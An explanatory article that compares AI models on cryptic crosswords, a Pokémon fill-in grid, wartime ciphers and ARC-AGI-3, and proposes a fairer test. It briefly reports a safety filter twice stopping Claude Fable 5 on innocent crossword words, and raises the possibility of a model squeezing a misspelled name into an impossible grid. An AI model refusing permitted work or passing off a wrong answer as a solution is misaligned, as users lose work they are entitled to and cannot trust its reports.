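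Nothing in the clue marks where the definition ends. A solver also has to ignore the obvious meaning, in which somebody seems to be raising money for a metal business. This is awkward for a language model, because the most natural reading of the words is usually misleading and the real instructions are about letters.

In 2024, Saha and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo a set of cryptic clues from the Guardian, with the answer lengths but no crossing letters. It solved 18.7%, about twice the previous best of 9.5%. Expert human solvers get about 99%. The model also solved 18.5% of Guardian clues published after its training ended, so it hadn't simply memorized old answers.

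GPT-4 Turbo's explanations were less reliable than its answers. On 100 easier cryptic clues from another publisher, it answered 65 correctly, but the team found factual or logical errors in its explanations for 17 of those.

Crossing letters helped a great deal. With 70% of the letters filled in, GPT-4 Turbo solved 76.3% of the Guardian clues. In 2026, Chatterjee found a similar effect with newer models while developing Darmok, which combines several general-purpose language models. In that experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5 each tried 463 clues from the London Times. Their success rates ranged from 31% to 56% with one known letter, from 57% to 75% with two, and from 81% to 94% with three.

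The known letters don't account for all of that increase. When 100 or fewer dictionary entries fitted the pattern, Chatterjee's program also listed them in the prompt, which happened more often when more letters were known. The comparison also used different clues at each level. Still, a model will probably score much lower on cryptic clues without a grid than on the whole puzzle.

### Gizmodo's trial

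The technology site Gizmodo ran that kind of test in July 2026. In *I Gave the Hardest Cryptic Crossword I Could Find*, Tom Hawking (2026) took five clues from a puzzle by David Astle, an Australian crossword setter who signs his work DA. Hawking, who co-founded a blog about these puzzles, says people joke that the initials stand for "don't attempt". He put the clues to ChatGPT, Claude Sonnet 5 and a chatbot called Oreate, and gave each answer a mark out of ten, which he called "entirely arbitrary".

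ChatGPT scored 27 out of 50, Oreate 21 and Claude 7. Hawking solved four of the clues, gave himself 40, and concluded that people still beat AI at cryptic crosswords. He named the Claude model but not the ChatGPT version, so ChatGPT's score could have come from any of several models and reasoning settings. Free accounts were still getting an older model in ordinary ChatGPT chats that month.

The easiest clue was "Wolfed peanut brittle, finally gluten-free! (3,2)". The solver has to remove N, the last letter of "gluten", from PEANUT and rearrange the rest to make ATE UP. ChatGPT and Oreate solved it. Claude answered EAT UP, which has the right letters but the wrong tense. In the full puzzle, a crossing letter in any of the first three squares would have exposed the mistake.

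The answer to the next clue, "A dyer backing reduced labour now and then (2,9)", was AT INTERVALS. "A dyer" is A TINTER, and "labour" is SLAVE, which loses its E and is reversed to make VALS. All three chatbots had trouble. ChatGPT at first rejected the right answer as the wrong length, and at various points insisted that Hawking had asked for (2,8) or (2,11). Claude reached the answer slowly and couldn't explain it. Only Oreate worked out that a dyer is a tinter.

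Claude scored 5 and 2 on these two clues, and its total was 7, so it scored nothing on the other three. Hawking complained that it "wanted money", so it may have reached the limit of a free account before it could answer them. If so, those zeros aren't evidence that it can't handle wordplay.

The marking also favored the human, Hawking, who gave himself ten points for each correct answer. ChatGPT got seven for ATE UP because it needed help with the explanation, and Claude got only two for a correct AT INTERVALS.

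The trial shows that someone who pasted a few very hard clues into a consumer chatbot in July 2026 could get wrong answers, muddled explanations and arguments about letter counts. But five hand-picked clues, tried without any crossing letters, can't support the article's claim that "we eat the machines for breakfast". Stronger models were already on sale, and they did far better when given the whole puzzle.

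### Whole championship puzzles

After the Times Crossword Championship in October 2026, Chatterjee gave its seven puzzles to several language models without Darmok's extra machinery. Each model received a whole puzzle in one prompt and tried it three times, for 21 attempts in all. The puzzles were new, so the models couldn't have learned the answers in training. Chatterjee reports these results:

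| Model | Perfect grids, out of 21 | Clues right, out of 630 | Median time | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 21 | 630 | 4 min 32 s | Nothing |
| Claude Fable 5 | 19 | 570 | 14 min 54 s | 2 refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 | 509 | 8 min 54 s | 3 timeouts, 1 server error, 1 wrong clue |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 15 | 450 | 4 min 33 s | 6 answers cut off at the length limit |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 | 488 | 4 min 0 s | Many wrong or missing answers |

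These puzzles were hard for people too. Of the 57 contestants in the human semifinals, only 11 solved all three puzzles without a mistake.

The models in the table, except for Gemini 3.1 Pro, rarely wrote a wrong answer. When they failed, they usually produced no grid. Anthropic's safety filter stopped Claude Fable 5 twice, probably because cryptic clues often contain innocent uses of words such as "shot" and "drug". Gemini 4 Argon sometimes rechecked the letters around one or two difficult clues until it reached its output limit, and lost all the answers it had already found.

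When Chatterjee doubled Argon's limit and repeated the three hardest puzzles, Argon finished all nine attempts and solved seven perfectly. In the other two, it made the same mistake on a clue whose answer was CONTEXT, which the solver gets by changing the S in CONTEST to an X. Argon understood the clue, found CONTEST and identified the change, but still wrote CONTEST.

GPT-5.6 Sol's results are the most useful for judging the Pokémon story, because Sol is the standard version of the model Goodside used. Sol returned 17 grids, of which 16 were perfect and the other had one wrong clue. Its performance varied between attempts at the same puzzle. On the championship final, it took about 10 minutes in one attempt, 19 in another and 30 in a third, and the fastest attempt contained the mistake. This variation is a good reason not to read much into a single run on a Pokémon grid.

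Even Astra's perfect score comes from only seven different puzzles. Its three attempts at each puzzle aren't independent, so a failure rate as high as about 35% would still be consistent with that score. Astra also had difficulty with Mephisto, a Sunday puzzle in the same newspaper that uses very obscure words. Darmok ran Astra in the background on 20 attempts at these puzzles, and it returned an answer before Darmok's other models finished, in 10 to 18 minutes, only three times.

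By this point, the models needed much less outside help than GPT-4 had in 2023. Chatterjee tested seven versions of his prompt on single clues, using Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5. Removing the advice on solving cryptics made no detectable difference, nor did removing the instruction to draft and then revise an answer.

When Gemini was not asked to explain the wordplay, it answered more of the clues in time, but the share of its answers that were correct fell from 98.5% to 90.1%. Having to explain its answers seems to have stopped it from guessing.

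### What clues test that a fill-in doesn't

EKANS is SNAKE spelled backwards, so a setter could clue it as "Snake turned over (5)". Anyone who sees the trick can write EKANS into an empty grid. In the earlier fill-in example, a solver had no reason to choose EKANS until MUK supplied its K.

To solve a clue like that, a model has to understand deliberately misleading language, come up with an answer from all English words, names and phrases, and know facts such as what a Galaxy is. A fill-in solver with a list of names doesn't have to do any of this.

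Clues can also settle a choice that the grid can't. PAUPERISE and PAUPERIZE are both British spellings. In one Times puzzle, no other answer crossed the letter where they differ, but the wordplay used PRIZE ("to value"), so only the Z spelling was right. A Pokémon solver choosing between NINETALES and NINETAILS has no wordplay to help.

A fill-in is harder in other ways. In a clued puzzle, a solver who gets stuck in one corner can start again in another, and each clue is a separate check on its answer. In a fill-in, all the evidence comes from the slots and the other names. The solver also has to keep track of which names it has used, because putting a name in the wrong slot always leaves at least one other slot with the wrong name. The grid also has five times as many answers as a typical Times cryptic.

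Running code helps much more with a fill-in than with a clued puzzle. A short program can solve a fill-in completely once it has the grid and the word list. In a clued puzzle, a program can count letters, look up patterns and check crossings, but the model still has to work out that "Galaxy cluster" means APPS. A high score on clued puzzles is therefore better evidence of skill with language than a solved fill-in, whether or not the model had tools.

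Models also seem to have become fairly good at answering clues well before they could manage a long search by themselves. GPT-4 Turbo answered two-fifths of New York Times clues in 2024. Waugh tested older models on logic puzzles that have rules but no word clues, and those released before late 2024 solved almost none of them. OpenAI's o3 solved 3.0% in early 2025, and scores rose sharply only from about November of that year. Solving a Pokémon grid without code depends almost entirely on search.

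## Is it a big deal for the future of AI?

Tom's Guide called the solved crossword "a huge deal for the future of AI", arguing that a model able to solve this "simple" puzzle could also handle difficult real-life problems. Whether that follows depends on how much the puzzle has in common with those problems.

Fitting Pokémon into the crossword grid is a constraint satisfaction problem, as are drawing up a school timetable, filling a hospital's night shifts and assigning airline crews to flights.

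### An exam timetable solved like a crossword

Suppose a school has to hold four exams in one hall over two days, with one session each morning and one each afternoon. It has four rules:

- The hall can hold only one exam at a time.
- History and Physics are long exams and need a morning.
- The French examiner can come only on Monday.
- Some students take both Music and Physics, so those two exams must be on different days.

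There are 4! = 24 ways to assign the exams to the sessions. History and Physics take the two mornings, so French and Music are in the afternoons, which leaves four arrangements. French has to be on Monday afternoon, so Music is on Tuesday afternoon. Physics can't be on the same day as Music, so it's on Monday morning and History is on Tuesday morning.

Each step has a counterpart in the Pokémon grid:

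| Fill-in puzzle | Exam timetable |
|---|---|
| Slot | Exam |
| Name | Session |
| A name must be as long as its slot | A long exam needs a morning |
| A letter is already in the grid | The French examiner can come only on Monday |
| Two answers must have the same letter at a crossing | Music and Physics must be on different days |
| No name may appear twice | The hall can hold only one exam at a time |

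With one main change, the short solver program described earlier would produce this timetable. It would check that two exams fall on different days instead of checking that two letters match.

Before any program can search for a timetable, though, somebody, often a specialist, has to turn the school's staff list, rooms and habits into variables and rules. If Goodside sent Sol Pro a picture and got back a finished grid, one general model did both the translation and the search. The best case for the headline is that a head teacher could get a new timetable the same way, from a photo of last year's and a few sentences about what has changed.

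The comparison with a school timetable is limited, because a crossword's rules are complete and agreed, while some of a school's rules are unwritten and some conflict. A short program can check every crossing in a Pokémon grid, but it can't check a timetable against rules that nobody wrote down. If no timetable satisfies everybody, someone also has to decide whether it is worse to give a student two exams in one day or to pay for a second hall.

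Schools and airlines have used scheduling software for decades. A general model could make scheduling cheaper and open it to people who can't program. That would matter a good deal in practice, but it would mostly widen access to something computers could already do.

### What can one success show?

Programs had been filling grids without clues since the 1970s, so the search itself wasn't new in July 2026. It may have been new for a general model to do the whole job from a single request. Checking that would require giving the same grid to older models and to other companies' models, and nobody seems to have published that comparison. If o3 could have solved the grid in 2025 by writing a Python program, the July result is little evidence of where AI is heading.

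Nobody seems to have published repeat runs either, and a single success puts only a weak limit on how often a model fails. Suppose a model solves grids like this one with probability $p$, and each attempt is independent. The chance of $n$ successes in a row is $p^n$. The usual one-sided 95% lower bound is the value of $p$ at which such a streak would happen only 5% of the time:

$$p^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p = 0.05^{1/n}.$$

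| Successes in a row, with no failures | Lower bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |

One success in one attempt rules out only success rates below 5%. A model that fails 19 times out of 20 would still occasionally pass a single test.

A best guess would be higher than the bound. Someone who started out thinking every success rate from 0% to 100% was equally likely would now estimate 67%, using Laplace's rule of succession. Sol's later results on championship crosswords, where 16 of its 21 attempts were perfect, also make a rate near 5% hard to believe. But those results are much better evidence than the Pokémon grid, and they came three months after the headline.

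The 5% figure also assumes that Goodside would have reported the attempt whatever happened. If someone tried ten puzzles and posted only a success, a model with a 5% success rate would have a 40% chance of producing at least one. Goodside's report of the failure on the 1,025-name grid makes selective reporting less likely, but he still chose the puzzle.

### Historical ciphers

In September and October 2026, people used OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, to read encrypted messages that had gone unsolved for years, which is a better reason to take the headline seriously.

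The best documented case is a German army message of 10 July 1941, known as MVUEH. It was encrypted with Enigma, a machine that replaced each letter with another by sending a current through a plugboard and three wheels. The wheels turned as the operator typed, so the same letter came out differently each time. To read a message, a codebreaker has to find which wheels were used, their order and positions, and which pairs of letters the plugboard swapped. With three wheels chosen from five and ten plugboard cables, there are about $1.6 \times 10^{20}$ combinations, not counting the ring setting, an extra adjustment on each wheel.

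*The MVUEH Break* (Weierud, 2026) gives the fullest account. Frode Weierud runs Crypto Cellar Research, a website that publishes unbroken Enigma messages, and he confirmed the solution. Carter Leffer had asked Astra only to see whether it could break any message on the site. Astra picked MVUEH as the most promising. It also identified a possible resemblance between MVUEH's text and that of the next message in the log, which Alex Shovkoplyas had broken in 2017.

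That gave Astra a crib, which is text a codebreaker expects to find in a message. After trying many other approaches, it settled on a repeated place name, ROSENOW ROSENOW. It wrote its own Enigma simulator and a software version of the Bombe, the machine British codebreakers used during the war.

A Bombe works much like the Pokémon solver. Enigma never encrypted a letter as itself, so the crib can't go anywhere that lines up one of its letters with the same letter in the encrypted text. For a 14-letter crib, this rules out about two-fifths of the places. For each remaining place and each wheel setting, the Bombe tries a guess for one plugboard connection and follows its consequences through the rest of the crib. A guess is wrong if it implies that one letter is plugged to two different letters. When every guess fails, the Bombe moves on to the next wheel setting.

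The answer is also easy to check, because a wrong key almost always turns the 82-letter message into gibberish rather than readable German. Weierud could tell immediately that Leffer had sent the correct key.

MVUEH was harder than the Pokémon grid in ways that matter for real problems. Whoever made the grid presumably knew the answer, but nobody alive knew what was in MVUEH or whether anyone could still recover it. Astra had to choose the target and how to attack it. The typed copy of the encrypted message contained errors, so even the right key would give a slightly garbled text. A fill-in solver would find no solution to a grid with a mistake like that. The left-hand wheel, which rarely moves during a message, also moved at the 72nd letter, and this made the message more complicated to break.

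Enigma had about $10^{20}$ possible combinations, far fewer than the Pokémon grid's $10^{152}$ arrangements. Counting possibilities is again a poor way to judge difficulty, because every crossing in the grid gives the solver information about two names, while trying an Enigma setting with the wheels in the wrong positions reveals almost nothing about the right ones.

Astra also had help from earlier human work. The text of MVUEH was almost identical to the message broken in 2017. The differences were a missing letter in *Bitte* ("please") and a signature that the sender had given only once. But the key was completely different, so the earlier solution couldn't directly decrypt the new message.

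The security expert Bruce Schneier called the break "pretty amazing" in *GPT-6 Astra Breaks an Old Enigma Message* (2026). But twelve other texts remained unbroken, according to Actu Alt Plus' *Enigma* (2026), and Astra had attempted the one that looked easiest. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 broke a second Enigma message within the same week, as Kurfürst reported in *Kryptologové jsou v šoku. AI vyřešila zprávy z druhé světové války* (2026), whereas the Pokémon grid has no similar second result.

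Another of the ciphers, ADFGVX, dates from the First World War. *GPT-6 Astra Solves a WWI German Radio Cipher* (prinz, 2026) explains its first stage. The sender fills a six-by-six square with the letters and digits, starting with a keyword, and labels the rows and columns A, D, F, G, V and X. The sender then replaces each letter of the message with the labels of its row and column. With the keyword HOUSE, for example, PRINZ becomes FX GD DX FV VD.

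In the standard form of the cipher, the sender then shuffles the result using a second keyword. If that keyword is ONIX, the sender writes the ten letters in rows of four beneath it:

```
O N I X
F X G D
D X F V
V D
```

Reading the columns in the alphabetical order of their headings (I, N, O, X) gives GFXXDFDVDV. This separates the two halves of most letters, so a codebreaker can't just count which pairs are most common.

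Astra's solution was a 1918 message warning German forces about an English cruiser and an Allied squadron near Crimea. According to Tyson's *ChatGPT-6 Astra cracks 108-year-old unsolved WWI German code for the first time* (2026), the message matched the logs of a British ship, HMS Canterbury. The logs are a stronger check than any crossword offers because they existed independently of the puzzle.

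The third example is the closest to how Goodside seems to have worked. *ChatGPT-6 Astra cracks 217-year-old Napoleonic code in just six hours* (Tyson, 2026) reports that a user gave Astra one image and one prompt, and six hours later it had deciphered 24 rows of invented symbols from the Napoleonic Wars, which contained troop orders. The model had to read the unfamiliar symbols correctly before it could work out what they stood for.

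These solutions support the idea that a general model can solve a hard problem with a checkable answer, but they don't show that anyone could have inferred this from the crossword. Astra belongs to a later generation than Sol Pro, and its success on Enigma depended on writing and running code, which Sol Pro may or may not have done for the crossword.

### A test where the rules are unknown

On 9 July, five days before the Tom's Guide article, GPT-5.6 did very badly on another kind of puzzle, scoring 7.78% on ARC-AGI-3. The score comes from *Results* by ARC Prize, a foundation that tests how well AI systems learn new tasks.

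In ARC-AGI-3, a model plays short turn-based games without instructions. It has to work out by trial and error what its actions do and what the goal is, and then reach that goal. People can solve all of the games. The test also compares how many actions the model needs with how many members of the public needed in the same games.

Unlike ARC-AGI-3, a fill-in gives the solver every rule at the start, and the solver only has to find an arrangement that satisfies them. Many difficult real-life problems are closer to ARC-AGI-3, at least at first. For example, a new hospital manager has to learn how the wards work before having anything to put into a scheduling program.

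The low score of 7.78% was less damning because GPT-5.6 was the first leading model that ARC Prize had verified as completing any of the games, as The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* pointed out. The full test cost almost $20,000 at the highest reasoning setting.

OpenAI also objected to the test setup, in which ARC Prize's software discarded the model's reasoning after each action. A person solving a crossword would also do badly if they forgot every deduction after writing each letter. OpenAI reran the test with two settings from its own programming interface, one that kept the reasoning between actions and one that summarized old material instead of cutting it off. Sol then scored 38.3%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

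With the new settings, Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The rise in scores from 7.8% to 38.3% is nearly fivefold, so the tripling in the title may refer to a different set of games. OpenAI added that Sol had beaten Pokémon FireRed, a full-length video game, which is arguably a more impressive Pokémon achievement than the crossword.

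François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted general settings that every customer could use, but not software built specially for the test. ARC Prize now reports results both ways. Its standard setup lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other setup, which it calls a provider adapter, also uses memory features designed by the model's maker. By December 2026, the best models had nearly perfect scores with an adapter:

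| Model | Standard setup | With the maker's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own test) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The standard scores for the last two models and for Argon come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. ARC Prize plans to launch a fourth version of the test in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

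The table shows that by September, Sol's 7.8% in July was no longer a good reason to think the headline was wrong about the future. It also shows that the same model's score can change by 30 percentage points or more depending on the software around it, so a result like Goodside's crossword is hard to interpret without knowing the setup.

The best scores also don't prove that AI can handle real life in general. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* points out that the games have fixed mechanics and definite goals, unlike much of the world. But the scores show that models can discover rules for themselves, which a fill-in puzzle can't test. At its highest reasoning setting, with the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

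In a separate setup where it could run code, Astra wrote its own tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added programs for combat and moving patrols, and compared its predictions with what happened. If Sol Pro wrote a crossword solver, it did a simpler version of this, with all the rules known in advance. ARC Prize treats Astra's results in this setup as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because the people in its tests couldn't run code.

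### What would a better test look like?

A fair test of the Tom's Guide claim would be relatively easy to run. It could use the first 50, 150, 300, 600 and 1,025 Pokémon, with 20 new grids at each size. A program would lay out the names at random, erase the letters, and discard any grid with more than one solution. Using new grids would also rule out memorized answers.

The model would then try every grid under four conditions:

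| | With the list of names | With only the theme |
|---|---|---|
| With code | Can it write a working solver? | Can it also get the names right? |
| Without code | Can it search in words? | Can it recall the names and search in words? |

That makes 400 attempts. In the main test, the model should get each grid as a list of slots, so that misread squares don't obscure the other results. Repeating one grid size with pictures would show how much worse the model does with them.

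At 1,000 tokens per slot, the attempts without code would use 85 million tokens and cost about $2,550 at Sol's list price, about an eighth of the cost of running GPT-5.6 on ARC-AGI-3. A Pro version would probably cost more. The attempts with code should need far fewer tokens.

Testing the model on 20 different grids is better than giving it 20 attempts at one grid, because it might find one layout unusually easy. If it solved all 20 at a given size, its success rate on such grids would probably be above 86%. Older models and models from other companies should get the same puzzles, because otherwise even a perfect score wouldn't show that anything had changed in July 2026.

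A few extra grids should have no solution, perhaps because one slot is a square too short. The model should report that these puzzles are impossible. If it squeezes in a misspelled name instead, it would be dangerous to trust it to schedule a hospital's night shifts.

The attempts with code matter most for a claim about practical problems, but even a perfect record on Pokémon grids wouldn't show that the model can solve real-life problems. To test that, the researchers could add timetabling problems of similar size, with the rules in ordinary prose, and leave out something essential, such as how many exams the hall can hold at once. A good planner would ask about the hall before filling in the timetable.
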